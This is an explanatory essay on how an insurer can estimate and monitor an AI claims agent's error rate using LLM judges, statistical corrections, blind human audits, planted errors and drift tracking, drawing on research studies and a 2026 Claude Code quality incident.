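A judge model is a second AI that marks the agent's outputs as right or wrong. It makes mistakes, but it is cheap enough to mark all 10,000 claims. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) showed how to combine many predictions with a few reliable labels without assuming anything about the quality of the predictions. The insurer would average the judge's marks over all claims, then subtract the judge's average error on a random sample that adjusters have checked.

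Suppose the judge flags 300 of the 10,000 claims (3%) as wrong. Adjusters check 200 random claims, of which the judge flagged 6. Four of those 6 are wrong, and the 194 unflagged claims are all correct. The judge flagged 3% of the checked claims, but only 2% were wrong, so it overstates the error rate by 1 percentage point. The corrected estimate for all the claims is 3% − 1% = 2%.

The human checks alone would also have given 2%, so the benefit of the judge is precision. With $n$ checked claims out of $N$, a flagged share $F$, and $s_d^2$ as the variance of the judge's error on a single claim, the standard error is

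$$\sqrt{\frac{s_d^2}{n}+\frac{F(1-F)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0099}{200}+\frac{0.0291}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.7 \text{ points}$$

instead of 1.0. The luck of the draw now matters mainly for the claims on which judge and adjuster disagree, and there are fewer of those than there are errors. Human checks alone would reach the same precision only with about 370 claims, at an extra cost of roughly 1,000 dollars.

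A weaker judge can make the estimate worse. If the judge still flags 3% of claims but catches only half of the errors, a sample of 200 will contain on average four false alarms and two misses. The standard error rises to 1.2 points, so the insurer would have done better to ignore the judge. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by using only part of the judge's information:

$$\hat{p} = E_{\text{checked}} + \lambda\,(F_{\text{all}} - F_{\text{checked}})$$

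Here $E_{\text{checked}}$ is the error rate the adjusters found, and the two $F$s are the shares of all claims and of checked claims that the judge flagged. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives almost exactly the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. With the best $\lambda$ for each, the standard error is about 0.6 points with the good judge and 0.9 with the weak one.

The checked claims used to correct the judge must not also be used to build it. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same data for both makes prediction errors look too small and confidence intervals too narrow. If an insurer keeps rewriting the judge's instructions until they fit last month's audit, it needs a new audit to correct the judge.

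The formula can also understate uncertainty when errors are rare. If the judge and the adjusters happened to agree on all 200 claims, it would give a standard error of only 0.17 points, but by the rule of three, they could still disagree on as many as 1.5% of all claims. The formula is reliable only when the sample contains a reasonable number of disagreements, and two is too few.

### Choosing claims by the judge's uncertainty

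In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) use a model's uncertainty to choose which cases people label. Uncertain cases are more likely to be selected, and weighting corrects for the uneven sampling.

Suppose the judge is unsure about 500 claims, of which 150 are wrong, and confident that the other 9,500 are right, although 50 of them are wrong. The best division of 200 checks is about 50 from the unsure group and 150 from the confident one, because the confident group is so large that even a low error rate matters. This division gives the estimated overall error rate a standard error of 0.65 percentage points.

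If the adjusters instead check 190 unsure claims and 10 confident ones, the standard error is 2.2 points, more than twice that of simple random sampling. About 19 times out of 20, they will find no error among the ten confident claims and estimate an overall rate of about 1.5%. The rest of the time, they will usually find one error and estimate about 11%. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns more generally that when uncertainty scores are poor, the estimates can become very noisy and the intervals wide.

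Gains in practice look moderate. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) simulated having people score only 30% of the writing samples in a study of whether an intervention improved writing quality. The estimate already used a model's predictions, and stratifying the sample cut its variance by a further 16% to 19%. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that stratifying saves the most when the judge predicts human ratings well on some kinds of case and poorly on others. The software library in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) can also use the prices of a judge's mark and an expert's check to calculate the sampling probabilities that give the most precise estimate for a given budget.

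### Correcting for a judge's known error rates

An older method, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests, uses the judge's catch rate $s$ (the share of wrong claims it flags) and its false-alarm rate $f$ (the share of right claims it flags). If the true error rate is $p$, the judge flags a share $F = sp + f(1-p)$ of all claims, so

$$p = \frac{F - f}{s - f}$$

In the worked example, the judge flagged all 4 wrong claims in the sample and 2 of the 196 right ones, so $s$ is 100% and $f$ is about 1.02%. The formula again gives 2%.

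But the catch rate is estimated from only four claims. A judge that catches only 40% of errors would catch four out of four about 2.5% of the time, and with that catch rate the formula would give 5.1%. A small change in the false-alarm rate matters just as much. If the true rate were 2.5%, the estimate would fall to 0.5%, and above 3% it would be negative. Negative estimates do occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a judge that checked whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For a film catalogue, it had only three human labels for estimating one of the judge's error rates, and three of four corrected figures were below zero.

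In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people see answers from two AI models and pick the better one. They used three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair, and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They treated a random 10% of the votes as human labels and repeated the test on 1,000 random splits, with 90% confidence intervals.

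| Method | How often the interval contained the true win rate | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's marks, uncorrected | From 0% to nearly 100%, depending on judge and pair | – |
| Prediction-powered inference | Slightly above 90% | 0.35–0.44 |
| Tuned version (PPI++) | About 90% | 0.27–0.30 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 0.76–0.96 |

An interval 0.76 wide barely narrows down a win rate that must lie between 0 and 1. Even in the best result, these judges were too weak to add anything, because the 41 to 49 human votes alone would have given an interval about 0.25 wide.

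Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, reached a similar result for the Rogan–Gladen method. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none was good enough to beat human evaluation alone with the same number of labels. The strongest, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came close. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

Their formula also shows why an accurate agent is hard to judge. Suppose a judge is equally accurate on right and wrong outputs and can mark an unlimited number of them. To beat human checks alone, it needs to be right about 85% of the time if half of the outputs are wrong, but slightly more than 98% of the time if 2% are wrong, which makes it about as reliable as the agent.

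Lee and colleagues still prefer Rogan–Gladen when the labelled cases come from an earlier period, because it stays correct if the share of wrong outputs changes but the judge's catch and false-alarm rates do not. Old labels would bias prediction-powered inference in that situation. But a new agent can also change those rates. Suppose the insurer's new version gets 4% of claims wrong, but its mistakes are more convincing and the judge catches only half of them. The judge will still flag about 3% of claims. With the old catch and false-alarm rates, the formula will still give 2%, so the insurer won't notice that the error rate has doubled.

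Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The gap between the judge's catch rate and its false-alarm rate, which measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Reusing the judge's error rates across the two models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates can't in general be carried over from one agent to another, and recommends auditing a random sample drawn with known probabilities. The insurer would therefore need new human checks after every change of agent.

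### When the judge makes the agent's mistakes

A judge is most useful when it catches errors it would be unlikely to make itself. But AI models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors overlapped. As judges, models overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given that answer itself.

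Buying judges from different companies doesn't solve this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation $\bar\rho$, the panel is worth about

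$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. The correlation was 0.56, so the three judges were worth about 1.4. A panel of ten judges, built by giving each of five smaller models two different prompts, had a correlation of 0.21 and was worth 3.5.

Mixing strong and weak judges gave more independent evidence, since the errors of a strong and a weak judge had a correlation of only 0.07. But the mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate than that of the three strong judges (91.5% compared with 93.3%). A different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a judge from a separate class of "decision models".

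Suppose the insurer's agent and judge both follow a manual that misstates a rule, so the judge flags only 20 of the 200 wrong claims, along with 100 right ones. The judge's uncorrected estimate of the agent's error rate is then 1.2%, below the 1.5% threshold, so the insurer would stop checking. Prediction-powered inference would still give 2% on average, since it corrects the judge with random human checks. But the insurer would gain almost nothing by paying for the judge, because even the tuned version of the method would cut the standard error by less than 1% compared with using the human checks alone.

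Simulations in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) support this distinction. Its intervals stayed valid when the judges were biased, when the correlation between their errors rose from about 0.16 to 0.82, and when all of them failed together on about 8% of cases. The randomised human audits made the intervals valid, and the judges affected only how many human labels the method needed. These results assume that the human labels are right.

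### When checkers see the answer first

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people checking an AI that they knew to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time". In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, before and after a conversation with GPT-3.5. The model answered three of the four correctly. People's accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model. Participants who also read the model's arguments for both answers were no more accurate overall, but they did better on the questions the model got wrong.

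The second study gave 106 freelancers 48 such questions over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. On average, the research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later group of 39 who earned a $15 bonus for almost every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest people gained confidence whenever they confirmed any part of the AI's argument. An adjuster could likewise confirm the invoice total and policy number, then approve a settlement that applies the wrong exclusion.

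Ten other people did the research without seeing the AI's answer and were right 73% of the time, about the same as the main groups. Two of them beat all 106 participants in the main study, and two did worse than nearly all of them. The researchers didn't assign these ten at random, so the comparison is only suggestive. But equal accuracy would favour hiding the answer, because an audit depends on how many of the AI's errors the checker finds. For example, an adjuster who copied the insurer's agent every time would be right on 98% of claims and find no errors.

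We have better evidence about hiding an AI judge's verdict from human checkers. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check the factual accuracy of 1,918 AI-written sentences. An AI judge that could search the web was right on 87.7% of them. The majority vote of unassisted people, who did not see the judge's verdict, was right on 80.6%. Using the human vote for the 280 sentences where the judge's confidence was 62% or less, and the judge's verdict for the rest, raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. On those 280 sentences, the human vote was right 71.3% of the time and the judge 60.5%.

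Jain and colleagues then varied what raters saw, using separate groups of about 72. Accuracy on the 280 hard sentences was 69.3% without help and 73.3% with only the judge's search results and quoted evidence. Adding the judge's reasoning and verdict helped when the judge was right but made raters less accurate than unassisted ones when it was wrong. Evidence alone helped when the judge was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and did no clear harm when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). The majority vote of raters with this evidence brought accuracy on the full set to 91.3%, though some of the gain may come from practice, since the raters could have taken part before. In a later round, unassisted raters had improved so much that the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the judge's verdict, reasoning and confidence lowered raters' accuracy.

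Sending people only the doubtful cases improved the final labels, but it left many of the judge's mistakes unseen. The reported figures imply that the judge made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them among the 1,638 sentences it was more confident about.

### Blind checks and second checks

Anchored checkers are especially harmful when their labels are used to correct a judge. For example, the judge that flags 3% of claims catches only half of the errors. If adjusters examine flagged claims carefully but accept every claim the judge marks as right, they will find an error rate of 1%. The correction will then lower the judge's estimate from 3% to 1%, and the insurer will conclude that checking isn't worthwhile. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its own design has this weakness, because the form its human labellers filled in showed them the judge's verdict.

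So adjusters should settle each audited claim from the original documents, without seeing the agent's decision or the judge's mark. Software can then compare the answers. The adjuster's first answer must be the one that counts, because the physicians who classified heart sounds before seeing an AI's advice still did badly after they could revise.

Settling a claim from scratch takes longer than reviewing a finished one. If each check costs 12 dollars instead of 6, the same budget pays for 100 checks instead of 200, and the standard error rises from 1.0 to 1.4 points. This can still be worthwhile, because extra checks can't make up for errors that adjusters overlook after seeing the agent's answer.

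Blind checkers also make mistakes, and when the agent is more accurate than they are, they will be wrong in most disagreements. A second adjuster should therefore settle every disagreement, seeing both answers without knowing which came from the agent.

Some agreements need a second check too. In the earlier example, the agent and the supervisor both relied on a mistaken manual and made the same error on 18 claims in 1,000. An audit of 200 claims would contain three or four such errors among about 193 agreements. Another adjuster using the same manual would probably miss them, so the insurer needs someone who works from the policy itself. If that person checks 50 randomly chosen agreements, they will find about one error on average, and each error found represents almost four among all the agreements. In roughly four audits out of ten they will find none, so the insurer should combine the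 results of several audits before concluding that its adjusters and its agent don't share mistakes.

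## Planting known errors to test the supervisor

Random audits measure how often the agent is wrong, but not how many of its errors the supervisor catches in everyday work. A supervisor who reads 1,000 claims and reports few errors may have an excellent agent, or may have missed most of its mistakes. To find out which, the insurer can put known errors among the claims and count how many the supervisor catches.

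Auditing claims that the supervisor has already reviewed is another option, but it is slow. An audit of 200 claims would contain about four real errors, too few to show whether the supervisor usually catches 40% of them or 80%. Planted errors take little work because the person who makes one already knows the correct answer.

### Estimating what got through

Suppose the insurer adds 50 wrong settlements to a batch of 1,000 real claims. The supervisor catches 30 of them, along with 12 real errors. If the supervisor catches real errors as often as planted ones, those 12 are 60% of the real errors in the batch:

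$$\text{real errors} \approx \frac{\text{real errors caught}}{\text{share of plants caught}} = \frac{12}{30/50} = 20$$

About 8 real errors therefore got through. A supervisor who counted only the 12 caught errors would estimate the agent's error rate at 1.2%, below the 1.5% threshold for checking, when the actual rate is about 2%.

The catch rate also affects whether checking is worth the money. At a 2% error rate, the supervisor would have to catch at least 75% of errors for checks to cover their cost, so this insurer should improve its checks before ordering more.

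With only 50 plants, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 45% to 74%, so the number of real errors could be anywhere from 16 to 27, even before allowing for chance in the 12 that the supervisor caught. More plants would narrow the interval, but they wouldn't correct the estimate if real errors are harder to catch than planted ones. If the supervisor caught only 40% of the real errors, there were 30 of them, 18 got through, and the agent's error rate was 3%.

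### Whether planted errors are as hard as real ones

Real errors are probably harder to catch than planted ones. An error planted by changing one figure in a correct settlement may leave an obvious mismatch, whereas the agent can make a mistake and then write a consistent explanation around it. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists read mammograms after an AI had read them. Of the 45 cancers the radiologists missed, the AI had also missed 32. Those cancers may have been hard for anyone to see, or the radiologists may have relied on the AI. Either way, a randomly chosen cancer would have been a poor test of whether the radiologists could catch the ones the AI missed.

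The kind of error planted also matters. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. Together the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. An insurer that plants only wrong figures won't learn whether its supervisor would notice a missing medical report.

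Having the same supervisor read the batch twice wouldn't solve the problem, because some errors are hard for a given person to see. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people searched displays that contained a common target and a rare one, and saw each display twice. They missed the same target both times in 12.8% of displays, compared with the 6.8% expected by chance.

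The insurer can make its plants more realistic by reusing errors that past audits found, although these leave out any errors the auditors couldn't detect. It can also test whether plants are as hard to catch as real errors. Auditors who don't know the supervisor's decisions would check a random sample of the reviewed claims, and the insurer would compare the supervisor's catch rate on the real errors they find with the catch rate on plants. It would need about 37 real errors to have an 80% chance of telling a 40% catch rate from a 60% one, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At four real errors per monthly audit, collecting them would take more than nine months.

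### Why people miss rare errors

People miss more targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with a search task that resembled baggage screening. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports that the participants missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Fleck and Mitroff found the same pattern when 20 people searched for tools among other objects. Those who couldn't change their answers missed 10% of the tools when tools appeared in 50% of searches, 19% when they appeared in 10%, and 31% when they appeared in 2%. Those who could press a key to correct their previous answer missed only 4%, 10% and 10%. Often they had seen the tool but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. Letting people correct their answers seems to work only for easy searches, however. *Comparing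 Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites later work in which people doing harder searches still missed rare targets when they could correct themselves. Inattention may be another cause. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses to it, based on an experiment with 60 people.

The best evidence from real work comes from a study that used planted cases. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 healthy ones to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where half of the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six in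 the laboratory. The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, but Evans and colleagues point out that radiologists should have been more motivated when they thought the patients were real.

The effect can be very large for the rarest targets. In a game with 78 kinds of illegal item to find, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A claims supervisor may likewise do well on familiar errors and badly on a kind that turns up twice a year. These were all visual tasks, though, and many took only seconds per image. Reading a claim takes longer and involves more reasoning, so the effect may be quite different in size.

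Outcome feedback can apparently make the problem worse. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on road hazards and immature blood cells in which people became reluctant to report rare targets only if they learned after each case whether they had been right. One explanation is that a long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers makes people demand stronger evidence before they report anything. Feedback on an accurate agent could therefore improve a supervisor's estimate of its error rate but also make the supervisor more likely to let a doubtful claim through.

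Planting errors also makes errors more common, which can distort the estimated catch rate. A batch of 1,050 with 50 plants and 20 real errors has an error rate of nearly 7%, and a supervisor may catch a larger share of errors in that batch than in an ordinary month at 2%. If so, the estimate of 20 real errors would still be right for that batch, but the 60% catch rate would be too high for normal work. Evans and colleagues avoided most of this problem by adding cases slowly enough that cancers rose only from about 0.3% of cases to 1%.

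### False threats on airport X-ray screens

Many airports routinely plant fake threats to test their screeners, using a system called threat image projection. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the images of 1% to 4% of real bags. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. Screeners in the European Union whose scores fall too low must take extra training.

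Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. About 100 images per screener gave a score with a reliability of 0.7, as long as screeners caught fewer than 90% on average. Reliability here means the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in performance, with the rest due to luck. A standard formula predicts how it rises when a test becomes $k$ times as long:

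$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first impression, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. By the formula, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 images and reaching 0.9 about 390. If claims behaved similarly, an insurer that planted 50 errors a month would need almost eight months to reach 0.9 and judge one supervisor fairly.

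The airport also ran nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past 474 of the screeners. Screeners who scored higher on fake threats were more likely to catch the real items. This supports using planted errors to compare supervisors, but it doesn't show that planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones. The same screeners could be best at both even if everyone catches real items less often than fake ones, and the estimate of missed errors would then still be too low.

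Some of the fake threats look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images. About 34% showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem was more common when the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray (65%) than inside a bag (8%).

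If supervisors learn to recognise planted errors, they will seem to catch a larger share of real errors than they do. Suppose the insurer's supervisor catches 45 of the 50 plants because they all have the same odd wording, but still catches only 12 of the 20 real errors. The insurer would estimate that there were 13 real errors and conclude that about one got through, when 8 did. To guard against this, it could ask an experienced adjuster to try to sort planted errors from real ones. If the adjuster can tell them apart, the supervisor can too. Replacing plants regularly also helps, and the airport in Buser and colleagues' study replaced at least a tenth of its images every year.

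There is less evidence on whether the system improves detection. *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection* (Cormier and Fobes, 1996) describes how the US aviation regulator planned to test this in San Francisco, Atlanta and Manila. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that airports that adopted the system detected more threats than airports that hadn't, and that screeners found the work more engaging. But the two groups of airports may have differed in other ways, and US performance data are classified.

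### Better detection through a higher believed error rate

Becker and colleagues tested the effect of planted targets directly in four experiments with students, who searched for rare letters among similar ones. In the last experiment, they added 50 planted targets to 150 real trials. One letter made up 80% of the planted targets and another made up 20%. Planting raised detection of the first letter on real trials from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the second rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. In an earlier experiment, detection of a letter that was never planted did not improve. Eye tracking showed that this happened because people looked first at items that resembled the letter planted most often.

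An insurer that plants mostly arithmetic mistakes may therefore train its supervisor to find arithmetic mistakes. The supervisor would catch a larger share of the planted errors but miss misapplied exclusions as often as before. The planted errors should match the mix of real errors, as far as audits reveal it.

Planted targets helped even when participants got no feedback on them. Becker and colleagues conclude that they work mainly by making people think the target is more common. This is awkward for anyone who wants calibrated supervisors, because the benefit seems to come from a belief that an accurate report of the error rate would correct.

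Plants may still affect people's behaviour when they know about them, however. Chen and Howe added fake tumours to a simulated breast-screening task, raising the frequency of targets from 4% to 44%, and told participants they had done so. In their more realistic experiment, participants probably found more of the real targets than pairs of observers working without plants, but the false-alarm rate nearly tripled, to about 20%. Participants were no better at telling targets from background. Most of them were students, and 44% is an extreme frequency, but a claims supervisor who behaved the same way would query 196 of the 980 correct settlements in every 1,000 to catch at most 8 more errors.

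Hidden planted errors distort the supervisor's beliefs more directly. If the insurer adds 200 planted errors to the month's 200 real ones, the agent appears to make about twice as many errors as it does. Among the 9,000 routine claims, 90 planted errors would raise the apparent error rate from 1% to about 2%, above the threshold for checking. A supervisor who believed that figure would check all the routine claims, even though they aren't worth checking.

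### Revealing plants and keeping them out of real use

The insurer should therefore tell supervisors in advance that it plants errors, and reveal each one soon after the decision, including those the supervisor missed, since the supervisor has most to learn from them. The supervisor can then leave the planted errors out when judging the agent. In the example, 30 of the 42 errors were planted, so only 12 count against the agent. In the mammography study, radiologists learned that a case was planted only if they tried to file an abnormal report. That suited an experiment, but it would teach supervisors nothing about their misses.

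Telling the supervisor which errors were planted may not fully correct their impression of the agent's error rate. In Becker and colleagues' study, feedback made it obvious which trials were planted, but those trials still improved detection, presumably by making targets seem common. The software should calculate the agent's error rate without the planted errors, so that the supervisor doesn't have to do it from memory.

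A planted error that the supervisor misses must also never take effect. In the example, the supervisor approves 20 wrong settlements, which would cost the insurer 8,000 dollars if it paid them. Evans and colleagues gave their planted mammograms fictitious names and numbers and blocked them from official interpretation. An insurer could use fictitious claimants in the same way. If it plants errors in real claims instead, it has to restore the agent's original settlement afterwards and have the supervisor review it again, as airport screeners do with a bag. The plant may have distracted the supervisor from a real error. The insurer also has to keep plants out of its random audits and any data it uses to train the next version of the agent.

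### Practice on failures before the work begins

Visual search experiments suggest that if an insurer showed supervisors many of the agent's mistakes during training, instead of planting errors throughout the year, the extra vigilance would soon fade. Chen and Howe describe a 2007 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched 1,000 luggage images, 2% of which contained targets. At intervals, they also searched bursts of 40 images, half of which contained targets, and received feedback. The bursts reduced misses on the rare targets to the level for common ones, but also led to more false alarms. The effect wears off within a few dozen images, and a claims supervisor might review that many claims on the first day.

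Early failures may affect trust for longer. In the colour-judging experiment by Holland and Neyedli, a poor start kept trust low even after the assistant became perfect. A training week full of failures could leave a supervisor with lasting distrust of the agent and only a day of better checking. This prediction combines results from two very different tasks, each lasting a single session, so it is a reason to test such training before relying on it, and to keep planting errors afterwards.

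### Trials with AI agents

Researchers seem to have run few recent trials in which they plant errors in an AI agent's work and count how many its supervisors catch. Dhanorkar and colleagues see a broader gap between research and practice, because most studies of AI oversight either use artificial checking tasks or are purely conceptual.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) comes close to a planted-error trial. In it, 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that produced correct work, visible failures or silent defects. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the problem, and some misread evidence of a defect. A supervisor's claim to have checked carefully is therefore weak evidence of what share of errors they catch.

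A better display may make people faster without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. People using the standard log of the agent's steps missed small errors that had large effects. A new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. If an insurer judged a new review screen by its supervisors' speed and confidence, it would consider the screen a clear success. Planting known errors could show whether the supervisors caught more of them with the new screen.

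Planted errors can also test a judge model. The best single system in Litvak's study caught 71 of the 100 errors and the worst caught 30, a difference that could easily go unnoticed in an ordinary audit with four real errors. But Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and a judge that flagged everything would catch every planted error. The insurer can measure false alarms using the many correct settlements in its random audits.

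## Noticing that reliability has changed

Each spot check shows how the agent did on one claim at one time. Last spring's checks are good evidence about today's error rate only if that rate has stayed roughly the same. Engineers use "drift" to mean a change in an AI's true error rate. A long record makes drift harder to see, because thousands of old checks outweigh a few hundred new ones in the overall average.

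Drift has several common causes. The developer may release a new version of the agent. The mix of claims may change, for instance after a flood or when the insurer starts selling a new kind of policy. A hospital may redesign its invoices, or a price list the agent consults may go out of date. People also adapt to the agent. Claimants learn which wording gets a claim paid, and staff who used to tidy up messy files may stop.

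Supervisors are unlikely to notice a change in an AI's reliability without help, because people adjust slowly even when they see every outcome. Most participants in the heart-sound experiment missed the AI's decline.

### A worse agent or harder claims

The overall error rate can rise even if the agent hasn't got worse at anything, because difficult claims may have become more common.

| | Complex share of claims | Errors on complex | Errors on routine | Overall |
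|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 11% | 1% | 2% |
| More complex claims | 20% | 11% | 1% | 3% |
| Agent worse on complex claims | 10% | 21% | 1% | 3% |
| Agent worse on both, fewer complex claims | 5% | 15% | 1.3% | 2% |

When complex claims become more common, the old error rates for each type of claim still hold. The insurer can keep its old checks, reweight them for the new mix, and find staff to check 2,000 complex claims instead of 1,000. When the agent gets worse on complex claims, the old checks of those claims no longer reflect its error rate on them, but the old checks of routine claims are still valid. In the last row, the agent has become less reliable, but the overall error rate doesn't show it. With the original mix of claims, that agent would get about 2.7% wrong.

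The insurer can track the share of complex claims without checking whether any decisions were correct, because it can count the complex claims in all 10,000 files. That count won't show whether complex claims are getting harder. To rule out harder claims as the cause of a change in the error rate, the insurer can keep 1,000 old claims with known answers and run each new version on them. A version with a 4% error rate would make about 40 mistakes instead of 20, and the insurer would know before launch. But old claims contain no new invoice formats or new kinds of fraud. A gradual launch includes those too. If a random half of this month's claims goes to the new version, both versions get the same mix, and the insurer can compare them with spot checks.

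### When the agent gets better

Old evidence can also make supervisors too wary. Suppose a new version gets only 1% of complex claims and 0.5% of routine ones wrong. A supervisor who still believes the error rate is 2% and checks everything will spend $60,000 a month to prevent $22,000 in losses.

Finding only 55 errors may correct that belief. But the mistake can last much longer if the supervisor has stopped giving the agent any complex claims, because there are no new outcomes to correct it. The insurer could keep sending the agent a small random share of those claims and check every one before paying.

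### Claude Code in spring 2026

A supervisor can't always count on the developer to say when something has changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one such case in detail, tracing complaints about the company's coding agent to three separate changes.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, to reduce delays | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
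| Bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

All three changes were in the software and instructions around the models. A supervisor who discarded old evidence only when the model's version number changed would have kept relying on it in March, because the version was still Opus 4.6.

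Users noticed the problem before the tests detected it. Anthropic began investigating their reports in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Each of the three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints didn't point to one cause. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on the dispute on 14 April, after two of the changes had been undone and before the third had begun.

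Anthropic deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort and announced the change inside the product. Its tests had shown that lower effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter delays. Most users kept the new default even after the company added notices explaining how to change it, so telling people about a change doesn't ensure that they act on it.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took over a week. Spot checks could easily have missed it too. If a similar bug affected 5% of the insurer's claims for 15 days and made the agent get a fifth of them wrong, the overall error rate would rise from 2% to 2.9%. At 200 checks a month, the insurer would check about 100 claims in that time, including about five affected ones, and would find about one error among those five.

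The instruction to write less had passed weeks of internal testing. Anthropic discovered the harm when it removed lines from the agent's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. A drop of about that size would take an agent from 98% right to 95% right, and it would then make two and a half times as many errors.

Anthropic has promised broader tests for every change to these instructions, and trial periods and gradual launches for any change that might reduce quality. It says that specific, reproducible examples from users made the fixes possible. An insurer should therefore ask its supplier to report changes to instructions, settings and tools as well as models, but it also needs its own checks.

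### Letting old checks fade

The simplest remedy is to give old checks less weight. Each month, the insurer multiplies its past counts of errors and checks by 0.8, then adds the new ones. With 200 checks a month, the record approaches a total weight of

$$200\,(1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots) = \frac{200}{1-0.8} = 1{,}000$$

and never exceeds it.

After two years at a 2% error rate, an ordinary record contains 96 errors in 4,800 checks, while the faded one contains about 20 in 1,000. If the rate then doubles to 4%, the ordinary record gives an estimate of 2.2% after three months and 2.4% after six, while the faded one gives 3.0% and 3.5%.

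Fading closes a fifth of the gap each month. A stronger discount would close it faster but make the estimate noisier when nothing has changed. If the true rate stays at 2%, the estimate with a discount factor of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.33 percentage points and falls below the 1.5% threshold for checking in roughly one month out of 15. With a factor of 0.5, the standard error is 0.57 points and the estimate falls below the threshold in about one month out of five.

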